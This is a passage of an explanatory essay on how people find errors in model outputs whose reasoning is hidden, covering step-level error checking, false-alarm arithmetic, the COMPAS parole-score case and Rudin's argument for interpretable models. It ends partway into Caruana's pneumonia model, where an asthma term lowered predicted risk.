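# Finding mistakes in a model's answers when its reasoning is hidden

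## What finding a mistake in an answer requires

Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. People now act on the output of these models. Parole boards read risk scores, radiologists get second opinions on chest X-rays, and programmers merge code from language models, which are models that generate text. Some of the answers are wrong and someone has to notice, but in most of these cases the person sees the answer and little or nothing of how the model arrived at it.

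How hard it is to find a mistake in an answer depends a great deal on what the person can see, as a school problem shows. A bathroom floor is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, and each tile is a six-inch square. What is the floor's area in square feet? Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used this problem to illustrate a study of how people check a model's working, *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. Suppose a model answers 60. That is a plausible size for a bathroom, but the right answer is 50.

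A reader who sees only the answer, 60, can redo the problem, but then there is no point in using the model. The reader can also check whether the answer is plausible, which would rule out 6,000 but not 60, or simply trust the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes the same problem for someone who learns from a program that a maze has a way out. That person can solve the maze, believe the program or ignore it.

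Now suppose the working comes with the answer:

1. 10 tiles × 6 inches = 60 inches, which is 5 feet.
2. 20 tiles × 6 inches = 120 inches, which is 12 feet.
3. 5 feet × 12 feet = 60 square feet.

Each line is a small claim that the reader can check separately. The first is correct, but the second is wrong because 120 inches make 10 feet. The third multiplies correctly but uses the wrong number from the second. This is why researchers who label mistakes in such working often record only the first false step and ignore whatever follows from it.

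### Noticing an error, finding it, repairing it

Detection means noticing that something is wrong, localization means finding the step or input where it went wrong, and correction means fixing it. People can often do one of these but not all three. For example, a builder who knows from the plans that the bathroom has 50 square feet can tell that "60" is wrong without reading any of the working, but can't tell where the error came from.

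In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested language models' ability to find mistakes separately from their ability to fix them. They collected 2,186 worked solutions to tasks such as putting words in alphabetical order, and asked five models to name the first wrong step or say that there was none. The best model, GPT-4, got this right about 53% of the time. When given the location of the mistake, models corrected wrong answers effectively and spoiled few right ones. Those models are long out of date, so the 53% figure can't be applied to current ones, but it is still useful to treat finding and fixing mistakes as separate tasks.

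In that collection, annotators with no special training agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistake was. Agreement was lower on harder material. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had models write step-by-step solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult problems. Six annotators independently read 18 of these solutions in a pilot. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step it was in. Counting answers one step apart as agreement raised the second figure to 64%. The annotators account for some of the gap, but some of it arises because two neighbouring steps can both be defensible as the place where an argument first goes wrong.

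For school mathematics the gap is smaller. Zhou and colleagues tested undergraduates, and those who read the working as plain text judged correctly whether a solution was right 73.5% of the time and named the faulty step 66.1% of the time. The first figure is hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. A student who answered "incorrect" every time without reading would have scored 90%, but would have found it much harder to name the faulty step.

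In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), participants reading plain step-by-step text identified the step with the planted error 95.5% of the time, a far higher figure than in the other study. The solutions averaged fewer than four steps, compared with four to seven in the other study, which probably explains part of the difference. The study had 50 participants, so each format received at most 50 judgements.

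### Right answers reached for wrong reasons

In the bathroom example, the model might answer 50 with this working: "There are 200 tiles. A tile has four sides, so four tiles make a square foot. 200 ÷ 4 = 50." The answer is right, but the reason for dividing by four makes no sense. Four six-inch tiles make a square foot only because two fit along each edge. A square foot takes nine four-inch tiles, so 200 of them would cover about 22 square feet, but the same rule would still give 50.

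Checking that answer alone can't reveal the fault in the model's reasoning, because the answer is correct. A reviewer has to read the reasoning or ask the model about a different bathroom.

Yeadon and colleagues found a reasoning error in 24 of the 154 solutions that reached the correct answer. Most of the errors were harmless because they were in an approach that the solution later dropped or repaired, were in side remarks, or were too small to affect the result. Only two of the 24 undermined the argument for the answer. One was in a solution to a problem about a violin with a mute on its bridge, which asked, among other things, whether a resonance frequency goes up or down. The solution reached "down" by arguing about the amplitude, which is a different quantity. The answer was still correct, because the mute adds mass, which lowers the frequency.

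Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported a much worse result in *Right Is Not Enough*. They gave competition mathematics problems to DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models whose training had rewarded correct final answers. Expert annotators judged that only 49.6% of the 117 correct answers rested on sound reasoning, and that none of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems did. Guo's team tested older models on different problems than Yeadon's, but the two teams also judged reasoning by different rules. Guo's annotators failed a solution for a logical gap or an unjustified conclusion, while Yeadon's accepted an omitted proof as long as nothing stated was false. A rate of "right for the wrong reason" means little unless readers know which rule the annotators followed.

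### Process and justification

"The reasoning behind an answer" can mean either the process or a justification. The process is the computation that produced the answer. A justification is an argument or piece of evidence that shows the answer is right, however it was found.

If a program says a maze can be solved and draws a route, a person can trace the route to check that it reaches the exit. The route justifies the answer even if the program found it by luck. A printout of every weight in a large linear model describes the model's process exactly, but it does not help the reader tell whether a particular answer is correct. Fok and Weld add that checking the route can confirm the answer but cannot refute it. A route that runs through a wall does not show that the maze has no solution, just as faulty working does not show that an answer is wrong.

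Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps someone decide about a single case only to the extent that it lets them verify that the answer is correct, ideally with less work than finding it took. They tabulated 29 results from experiments in which people made decisions with a model's advice and an explanation. In five, the explanation let people check the answer, and in all five the person and the model together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but people did just as well without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the results themselves, already knowing how each had turned out.

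Language models blur the distinction because many of them write text that looks like a process before their final answer. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Lim and colleagues ask only whether such traces help a reader check the result, and do not treat them as faithful records of the model's internal computation. A reader can check the three lines about the bathroom whether or not they describe what happened inside the model.

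### Black boxes and explanations of them

A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes two kinds, though a model can be both. Some models are too complicated for any human to comprehend, and large neural networks are the usual example. Others are proprietary, with formulas that may be simple but that their owners keep secret. The difference matters for finding errors because a court could order a company to disclose a secret formula, but the same order would help much less with a neural network.

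An inherently interpretable model has a restricted form so that people can follow the calculation it actually performs. For example, a lender might add two points for each missed payment and one for each open loan, then refuse anyone with more than six points. An applicant can work out this score by hand.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output produced after the fact, typically with a second model that imitates the first. The explanation is faithful if it describes what the first model computed, which good imitation does not guarantee. For example, if a lender's black-box model decides on income alone, a second model that uses only postcodes might reproduce most of its decisions, because rich and poor people tend to live in different places. But "refused because of the postcode" would be a false explanation, since the lender's model doesn't use postcodes.

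Rudin argues that people should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes afterwards. She holds that such explanations are often unreliable or misleading, and that interpretable models are often just as accurate as black boxes.

### Counting catches and false alarms

Reviewers miss some wrong answers, and they also raise false alarms, marking correct answers or steps as wrong. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the wrong answers and raises a false alarm on 10% of the correct ones will flag 50 wrong answers and 90 correct ones.

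| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Right answers | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| All answers | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 flagged answers, 50 are wrong, so nearly two-thirds of the flags are false alarms. Of the 860 accepted answers, 50 are also wrong, so reviewing has reduced the error rate from 10% to 5.8%. Accepting a wrong answer from a model, as the reviewer does in these cases, is called over-reliance.

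False-alarm rates can change with something as minor as layout. Lim and colleagues found that participants wrongly flagged 7.7% of correct solutions written in plain steps, but 20.8% when the same model had split the problem into subproblems. At the higher rate, the example above would have 187 false alarms instead of 90. When asked afterwards which format helped them locate errors, participants picked the subproblem format most often.

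A high catch rate is useful only alongside the share of all answers the reviewer flagged. When Yeadon and colleagues had eight language models review the physics solutions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught 97% of the flawed ones, the highest rate of the eight, but it flagged 94.5% of all the solutions.

Agreement with the model is an even poorer guide. The reviewer in the table accepts 86% of the answers. A second reviewer who flagged 14% of the answers at random, without reading them, would also accept 86%. But the random flags would catch only 14 of the 100 wrong answers. Of the 860 accepted answers, 86 would be wrong, which is the same 10% error rate as before the review.

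Plain accuracy is an even worse measure. The first reviewer judges 860 of the 1,000 answers correctly (810 accepted and 50 flagged), while someone who accepted every answer without reading it would judge 900 correctly.

Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, separates a reviewer's sensitivity from their criterion, which these figures combine. Sensitivity is the ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, and the criterion is how much evidence the reviewer wants before flagging an answer. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied the theory to people who oversee AI systems. If a reviewer flags a share H of the wrong answers and a share F of the right ones, sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The careful reviewer, with H = 0.5 and F =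 0.1, has a d′ of about 1.28, while the random one, with H = F = 0.14, has a d′ of zero. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies reporting only accuracy and agreement cannot show when a system's design has shifted the criterion.

People have some ability to tell good AI advice from bad, but not much. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to faked videos. When the AI contradicted a person's own judgement, people switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Someone with no ability to tell the difference would switch equally often in both cases. In about two-thirds of cases the person and the AI already agreed, so a high agreement figure can largely reflect cases where nobody had to change their mind.

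### Who does the looking

The person affected by an answer, such as a loan applicant or a prisoner, often knows facts about the case that nobody else involved knows. The applicant may have missed one payment when the form lists four. The applicant can spot that error without understanding the model, but needs to see the inputs to find it and needs some way of getting them changed to correct it.

A user who has to make a decision based on one answer benefits from a justification that takes less time to check than the task would take to do. An expert reviewer can use much more detail because they know the subject well enough to test individual steps, provided that false alarms don't use up the time available.

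Developers and auditors care less about any single answer than about mistakes that will recur. They need many cases and access to the model, and the model's process matters to them in its own right. Fok and Weld think faithfulness is largely irrelevant to someone deciding one case, but they accept that a faithful explanation may well help to debug a model. The rule about four-sided tiles does no harm to the owner of the bathroom with six-inch tiles, but a developer would want to find it before the next customer orders four-inch tiles.

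## A parole score with an error in its inputs, and Rudin's argument

In 2016 a parole board denied parole to Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner at the Eastern Correctional Facility in upstate New York, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. He had a high score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime, and one of the inputs to that score was wrong.

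The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler told Rodríguez's story in an opinion piece, *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (The New York Times, 2017). The company that makes COMPAS treats the weight of each input as a trade secret, so Rodríguez had to work out for himself what had gone wrong. Rudin, Wang and Coker note in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) that he found the faulty input only after the board had refused him parole.

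In 2017 he went back to the board with the same score. He could point to the wrong input, but he couldn't show how it had affected the score. He also couldn't persuade anyone to correct it, so he had to argue that the board should release him despite the score. The board agreed, and he left prison in mid-May.

Rodríguez knew there was an error and where it was, but he still could not get it corrected. Rudin and colleagues conclude from his case that people need to see both the inputs to their scores and the rule that turns those inputs into a score.

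Wexler thinks he might have gone home much earlier if he had been able to contest the calculation. That is plausible but hard to establish. She doesn't name the faulty input, and if it had a small weight, his score might have stayed high even after a correction. A low score also doesn't guarantee release. For *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*, the Vera Institute, a criminal justice research group, reviewed 168 transcripts from New York cases in which the board had denied parole. In 85% of them, the person had a low COMPAS score for violence and arrest. The sample was not representative and contained only denials, so it can't show how much the scores matter.

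### What COMPAS computes

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its owner, Northpointe, now trades as equivant. Staff fill in a 137-item questionnaire about a person's criminal record, schooling, work and family, including how hard the person finds it to get a job that pays more than the minimum wage. The software turns the answers into several scores, each from 1 (lowest risk) to 10, scaled against the local population.

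The company's guide for practitioners gives a formula for the risk of violent crime, before scaling. With a separate label for each weight, it is:

score = −(w₁ × age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × vocational and educational problems) + (w₅ × history of noncompliance)

The last three terms are subscales, each combining several questionnaire items. The company keeps the weights and the method of combining items into subscales secret.

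This is a short sum. Experts designed it without machine learning, and Rudin remarks that, going by its documentation, COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. Secrecy therefore stopped Rodríguez much more than complexity did. He could have redone the calculation on paper if he'd had the weights and the subscale rules.

Northpointe has answered that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to the variables, the logic and the scoring. Rudin, Wang and Coker point out in their reply to the company, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), that "the agency" does not include the person being scored.

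Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, was in that position. A judge sentenced him to six years in prison, partly because of his COMPAS rating, and the court barred him from learning how COMPAS weighed its inputs, according to CDT's *Trade Secrets and Algorithms as Barriers to Social Justice* (2017). The state's Supreme Court rejected his challenge in 2016, reasoning that the score was only advice that judges could discount. The law professor Brandon Garrett, whom Rudin and colleagues quote, found it ironic that the judge who was supposed to discount the score understood the calculation no better than the defence did.

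### Rudin's argument

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, counts wrongful denials of parole among the harms that black boxes have already caused. Her argument against them starts from the claim that a simple model can usually predict as well as a complicated one when the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as ages and numbers of arrests. Many researchers assume the opposite. The next section returns to this claim with the pneumonia model. If a simple model predicts equally well, nobody gains anything from using the complicated one, and having to explain it afterwards is an avoidable problem.

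She thinks the repair is bad, too. An explanation that matched a black box in every case could replace it, so one that can't replace it must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know when. Other explanations leave out so much that nobody can use them. Anyone who troubleshoots a black box with an explanation attached has to troubleshoot two models.

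Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more work. Restricting a model's form makes a good one computationally harder to find, and someone who knows the subject has to decide what "interpretable" should mean there. She argues that when the stakes are high, analysts' time costs less than a flawed model. She also rejects the idea that only black boxes can find subtle patterns in data, because an interpretable model might also find a pattern that is strong enough to improve predictions. She allows that some high-stakes task may need a black box, but wrote that she had not encountered such a task in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and lending.

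The rest of her argument is about the people who handle the scores, and it applies even to a formula as simple as COMPAS's, as long as the formula is secret.

Judges and parole boards have to combine the score with what they know that is not in the questionnaire. COMPAS does not count the seriousness of the current charge. In data from Broward County, Florida, Rudin and colleagues found a man charged with kidnapping who had no prior crimes and a score of 1, the lowest possible. A judge who knows that the charge is missing can allow for it, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know, and a judge who assumes the score already covers it may let a dangerous person go.

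Even a judge who does know this can't tell how much weight to give the current charge relative to the score. If the formula were public, the judge could see how many points a second arrest adds and consider whether the current charge is more or less serious than that. Rodríguez's parole board had the same difficulty with information in his favor. It couldn't tell how far his excellent prison record should offset his high score.

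### How often a long form contains a mistake

People type in the answers to a COMPAS questionnaire and sometimes make mistakes. Rudin supposes that 1% of entries are wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that a form with n entries contains at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Entries on the form | Chance of at least one mistake |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3% |
| 26 | 23% |
| 130 | 73% |

Rudin uses the bottom row. She puts the number of factors in COMPAS at more than 130 and concludes that over half of all forms would contain a mistake. In the 2018 paper, she and her colleagues made the stronger claim that almost every form could have several wrong entries. That is an exaggeration at an error rate of 1%, since only about 40% of forms with 137 entries would have two or more errors.

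The company, equivant, disputes the number of factors. In its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances*, it stated that the risk assessment has "six inputs only" and that most of the 137 items identify a person's needs, such as treatment. The correction is fair, but what the company counts as one input can be a whole subscale. The formula for violent crime has five inputs, and in their 2020 reply Rudin and colleagues accepted that up to 26 questionnaire items feed into it. The middle row of the table therefore applies to that score, and the risk of an input error is about a third of what Rudin's figure implies.

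The 1% is an illustration, and nobody in this dispute measured it. Many mistakes would also be too small to change a score's level. On a form with three entries, mistakes are rarer, but each entry matters more, so a mistake is more likely to change the result. Rudin and her colleagues give an example from California, which used a very simple scoring system. Someone entered a defendant's criminal history figure as much lower than it was, a court released him before trial, and he murdered a bystander.

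The better argument for short forms is that people can check them. A prisoner can compare three entries with his own record in a minute. Rodríguez had a long form, and he noticed the mistake only when the board refused him parole and he had a reason to look closely.

Rudin and colleagues looked for wrong scores from outside by searching the Broward County data for people with long records and low scores. They found a man with 28 prior charges, including 11 counts of armed robbery, whose score for violence was 1. In the published formula, only the two age terms can lower a score, so they argued that such a score should be impossible unless someone had entered the inputs wrongly or left them out. Northpointe later told them that COMPAS counts arrests, not charges. One arrest can lead to many charges, so some of these scores may be less strange than they look. The researchers could tell that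 something was odd, but they could not find out whether the cause was a typing mistake, a missing record or the formula working as designed.

### A model with three rules

Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is a list of rules short enough to memorize. It comes from CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), an algorithm that she helped to develop and that searches data for if-then patterns. From the Broward County records it produced this model:

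1. If the person is aged 18–20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list has three rules, since the last line is only the default. Suppose a clerk records four prior offences for a 30-year-old who has only three. The third rule then predicts an arrest. The man can point to that rule and use his record to show that the correct figure changes the prediction to "no arrest", an argument Rodríguez could not make to his parole board.

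The rules look like something an experienced officer might jot down, but an algorithm chose them by solving an optimization problem. Out of all the rule lists it could build, CORELS looks for the one with the lowest value of:

(share of people in the training data that the list misclassifies) + λ × (number of rules)

The number λ (lambda) is the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Suppose a list of three rules misclassifies 340 people out of 1,000. Its total is 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. Adding a fourth rule that reduces the errors to 335 gives 0.335 + 0.04 = 0.375, which is worse, so CORELS keeps the shorter list.

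Older methods added rules one at a time and then pruned them, and they could end up with 200 conditions where five would have done equally well. Checking every possible list would take far too long even on a small dataset. CORELS uses theorems to discard huge numbers of lists without testing them, and it solved the Broward County problem in under a minute. The word "certifiably" means that no other list of the permitted kind gets a lower total on the same training data, not that the predictions are good.

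The three rules' predictions are mediocre, and so are those of COMPAS. Rudin reports that the two models are equally accurate on the Broward County data, with similar rates of each kind of error. According to Criminal Legal News, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was 65% accurate, while people with no training who knew seven facts about each defendant were 67% accurate. COMPAS is therefore wrong about roughly one person in three, and so are the three rules if Rudin's comparison holds.

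The company welcomed Dressel and Farid's result. It replied that COMPAS meets the accepted standard for such tools, an AUC of 0.70. This means that if you pick one person who goes on to reoffend and one who doesn't, the first has the higher score about 70% of the time. The company also suspected that Dressel and Farid had tested their own simple two-question scale on the same data they used to build it, which would make the scale look more accurate than it is.

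At this error rate, about a third of the forecasts are wrong even when the form is filled in correctly, and nobody at a parole hearing can tell which ones. Publishing the rules lets people see how a score was produced and check its inputs and arithmetic, but it doesn't justify believing that this particular man will commit another crime.

Publishing the model does let people criticize the model itself. Anyone who reads the first rule can see that it predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no prior offences. Rudin and her colleagues say they do not recommend using the list. Their point is that people can criticize it.

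### The dispute with ProPublica

In 2016 ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, published the best-known attempt to find a fault in COMPAS from outside. Its reporters analyzed thousands of scores from Broward County and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Rudin and colleagues reject the reporters' two main pieces of evidence.

For one of them, the reporters built a statistical model that predicted COMPAS scores from age, criminal history, sex and race. Race had a large effect in this model, which they took to mean that Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants of the same age with the same record.

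Rudin objects that ProPublica's model only imitates COMPAS, which might be using something correlated with race. She mainly suspects age. In the Broward County data, the median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. ProPublica modeled scores as falling in a straight line with age. If they actually fall fastest at the youngest ages, a straight line underestimates scores for the youngest people, and the model can make up the difference by adding points for race.

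To find out how the score really depends on age, Rudin and her colleagues used the fact that only the two age terms can lower a score. Among people of the same age, the lowest score should belong to someone with no earlier record. The team plotted everyone's score against their age and looked at the bottom edge of the points. This edge was bent, although the company's published formula implies a straight line. The unscaled score for general reoffending dropped by 0.056 a year up to the age of about 33, by 0.032 a year until about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

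The researchers subtracted this age effect from each score and tried to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. Including race made little difference, and they concluded that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" after accounting for age and criminal history.

ProPublica's other evidence was that, among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS had labelled a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants as high risk. Rudin and her colleagues do not dispute the figures, but they show that a rule using only age, which predicts an arrest for anyone aged 24 or under, also has a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, by about ten percentage points. The gap for COMPAS was larger, though they think age together with other factors may explain it. Whether such a gap is unfair depends on whether it is fair to use age at all, which can't be settled with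 statistics.

Other researchers had already criticized the analysis. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in a journal about probation, concluded that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had failed to show racial bias.

Rudin's team makes a good case that ProPublica's statistical model can't support its reporters' conclusion. Their case that COMPAS ignores race is weaker, because adding race improved the predictions in all eight of their comparisons, though only by 1.5% to 3%. They also had no data on the questions about work, education and drug use, and they expected the answers to be highly correlated with race. Only the company that makes COMPAS can check their reconstruction. The company has come close to confirming the part about age, by replying that the formula in its guide was an informal description and that the guide wasn't the place to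 discuss transformations of the variables.

Rudin and colleagues say they could find the error in ProPublica's analysis only because the reporters had published their data and code. The company's guide had described the effect of age wrongly, or at least misleadingly, and researchers had already written many papers on COMPAS without noticing.

### Who pays for a mistake

A typing mistake can keep someone in prison for extra years at no loss to the company that sold the score. Rudin thinks sellers therefore have little reason to make their models easy to check. Sellers also have a reason to make their models complicated, because outsiders could work out a very simple secret formula from its results.

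Her example from outside the courts is BreezoMeter, a company whose machine-learning model supplied Google with air-quality ratings during the 2018 California wildfires. The model rated the air as good and ideal for outdoor activities when several other models rated it dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) adds that Google was showing these ratings in place of the Environmental Protection Agency's official index.

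People caught this error easily because they could compare the answer with other evidence, even if it was only the ash. Rudin expects that the public will never learn what caused it. The episode supports her point about secrecy, but it is weaker evidence for interpretable models. Nobody outside the company knows whether the model or its input measurements were wrong, and bad measurements would make an interpretable model's answers wrong too.

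Rudin proposes two possible laws. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would allow black boxes but require organizations that introduce them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then judge whether the secrecy or complexity was justified, and sellers would have to try interpretable methods. On her evidence, the stricter law would rule out COMPAS. She admits that applying it too broadly might lead companies to stop working on problems where machine learning could help.

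Rudin does not want courts to give up scores altogether. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction* (2020) credits risk assessments with reducing costs, racial disparity and imprisonment in some places. Rudin and her colleagues also point out that a judge who decides without a score is inconsistent and is a black box too.

Rudin and Wexler both answer the objection that companies won't build models if these laws stop them from keeping the models secret. Rudin replies that governments could pay a lump sum for a model and then publish it, and that academics and charities would gladly build models too. They have already built some that predict reoffending. Wexler replies that trade secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing information, and a defence lawyer is not a competitor. In civil cases, courts often order a company to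 disclose secrets to the other side under a protective order, which forbids passing them on. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, Wexler argues that criminal courts should give trade secrets no special privilege either.

Wexler's remedy is much more modest than Rudin's, but it would have been enough for Rodríguez, because an expert could have read the COMPAS formula under a protective order and recalculated his score. Rudin's stricter law would matter more for someone whose score came from a large neural network.

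Another objection is that people will game a model once they know how it works. Rudin thinks this mostly happens when a model measures the wrong things. If a credit score measures creditworthiness, people who try to raise their scores will become more creditworthy. A parole score based on age and past arrests is hard to game for a different reason, since nobody can change their age or erase a past arrest. COMPAS, however, uses answers about finding work, which are easier to fake.

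People may have no way to improve a score that they cannot manipulate. In Louisiana, a law now gives much of the parole board's power to a scoring tool called TIGER. ProPublica reports that the tool uses factors prisoners cannot change and does not count their efforts to rehabilitate themselves. The three CORELS rules would not have counted Rodríguez's prison record either. Rudin and her colleagues say they want a public score to be a starting point that a judge or board can adjust for what the data leave out. They do not want decisions to depend only on age and criminal history.

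Some researchers think that companies can keep their models secret and still treat people fairly if they provide counterfactual explanations, which tell people what change in their data would have changed the result. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. Rudin doubts that this is enough, because there are usually several such changes and the bank doesn't know which would be easiest for the applicant, who may find it simpler to save money than to get a better-paid job.

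That is a sound objection when people want advice on what to do next. But Rodríguez only wanted to know what his score would have been with the right input. The company could have rerun the calculation and told him the result without revealing any weights. His case therefore supports a right to recalculation at least as well as it supports publishing the formula. Recalculation, however, helps only people who have already spotted a mistake in their inputs, and they have to trust the company's answer.

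### COMPAS today, and the law in Europe

COMPAS is still used in hundreds of jurisdictions, according to Severson's draft report, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026). The report describes how a county jail in New Mexico uses it to choose a security level for new inmates. Staff at the jail can override the program for any of 14 approved reasons, and did so in about 4.8% of cases. The weights are still secret, although in 2020 Rudin and her colleagues welcomed signs that the company was trying to make the model public under a patent.

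European law has moved further towards a right to an explanation. When Rudin wrote, the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, was new, and she complained that it was unclear whether the explanations it required had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

The EU's Court of Justice answered part of this question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because an automated credit check rated the customer a poor risk. The court held that such people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula is not enough, because the person has to be able to understand the explanation. The court suggested that it might help to say how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show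 the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see.

The word "actually" goes some way towards the faithfulness Rudin wanted. The court's suggestion about different data is also close to what Rodríguez needed, but the regulation does not cover the authorities that carry out criminal sentences, so it would not have helped a prisoner in his position even in Europe. The EU's 2024 AI Act is broader in this respect. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision, and the Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing whether someone will reoffend. Neither law requires an interpretable model, so an organization can still meet its duty by explaining a black box afterwards.

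## A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

Rodríguez's parole score was based on a wrong entry in a form. In the pneumonia case, the records were accurate and nobody kept a formula secret, but the models still learned a pattern that could have killed patients.

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large healthcare project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die (about one in ten did). With such predictions, hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which costs less and is safer for people who aren't very ill.

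Caruana, Lou and colleagues described the project two decades later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The most accurate models were neural networks. A less accurate method produced if-then rules that people could read, and one of them was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients.

Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the rule matched the records, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the intensive care that was keeping them alive.

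The researchers inferred that the neural networks must have learned the asthma rule, since a simpler method had, but nobody saw the rule in the networks themselves. They knew several ways to repair it, such as training a network without the asthma patients, but they worried about other patterns of the same kind. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got extra care, a network could have learned, without anyone noticing, that pregnancy lowers risk.

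So they chose logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about a patient by a weight and adds up the results. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they only had to change one weight to fix that. Logistic regression was less accurate than the networks. On one of the project's datasets, the networks scored 0.86 on AUC, the ranking measure that the owner of COMPAS cites, and logistic regression scored 0.77.

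### Why accuracy tests could not show the error

Researchers usually test a model on records held back from training. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of asthma patients die when they get intensive care and that 20% would die at home. If hospitals send nearly all asthma patients to intensive care, the training records and the test records both show a death rate of about 5%. A model that predicts 5% would then pass the test and one that predicts 20% would fail, even though a doctor needs the 20% figure before sending someone home.

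Fixing the asthma rule would therefore make a model's test results slightly worse. Training on more records of the same kind wouldn't fix the rule. In a talk about this case, Caruana (2017) said that even a model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, wouldn't be safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

Someone who already suspected a problem with asthma could have tested a neural network without looking inside it, by entering the same patient with and without asthma and comparing the two risks. The records held only 46 facts about each patient, so the researchers could have tested every one of them this way. But in a neural network the effect of asthma can depend on all the other inputs, so the result for one patient may not hold for the next, and there are far too many combinations of inputs to try them all.

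### A model made of curves

Caruana's team went back to one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a generalized additive model with pairwise terms (GA2M), a kind of model they could read in full.

Logistic regression has to treat each extra year of age alike, whether the patient is turning 30 or 80. A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces the single weight for age with a curve, which can be flat in one place and steep in another. It has one curve for each feature, as researchers call the facts about a patient, and adds up the results. A GA2M also has terms for some pairs of features:

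g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g turns that probability into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because any sum of log odds converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. The number β₀ is the baseline, each fⱼ is the curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is the term for a pair of features.

The software first fits a curve for each feature. It then looks for pairs of features that explain some of the remaining error, ranks them, and keeps the best few. The pneumonia model kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which brought it to 56 terms with the 46 single features.

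A doctor can read each single-feature term as a graph, with the feature along the bottom and the points of risk up the side. Values above zero raise the risk and values below zero lower it. The age curve is flat at −0.27 up to the age of 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A baseline risk of 10% is −2.2 in log odds, so an 86-year-old whose other terms came to zero would have −2.2 + 0.35 = −1.85, or a risk of about 14%. For a 40-year-old, the sum is −2.47, or about 8%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which multiplies the odds of dying by 2.7 or more.

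The terms for pairs are heat maps. The map for age and cancer, for instance, has its highest risk among the youngest cancer patients.

The model's prediction is the sum of the values on these graphs, so a doctor who reads them sees the actual calculation, not an explanation constructed afterward.

### Finding the asthma term and changing it

Asthma had its own graph, which was below zero for patients with asthma, meaning that it lowered their predicted risk. Anyone who knows that asthma is dangerous for pneumonia patients can see that this is wrong and exactly where to change it.

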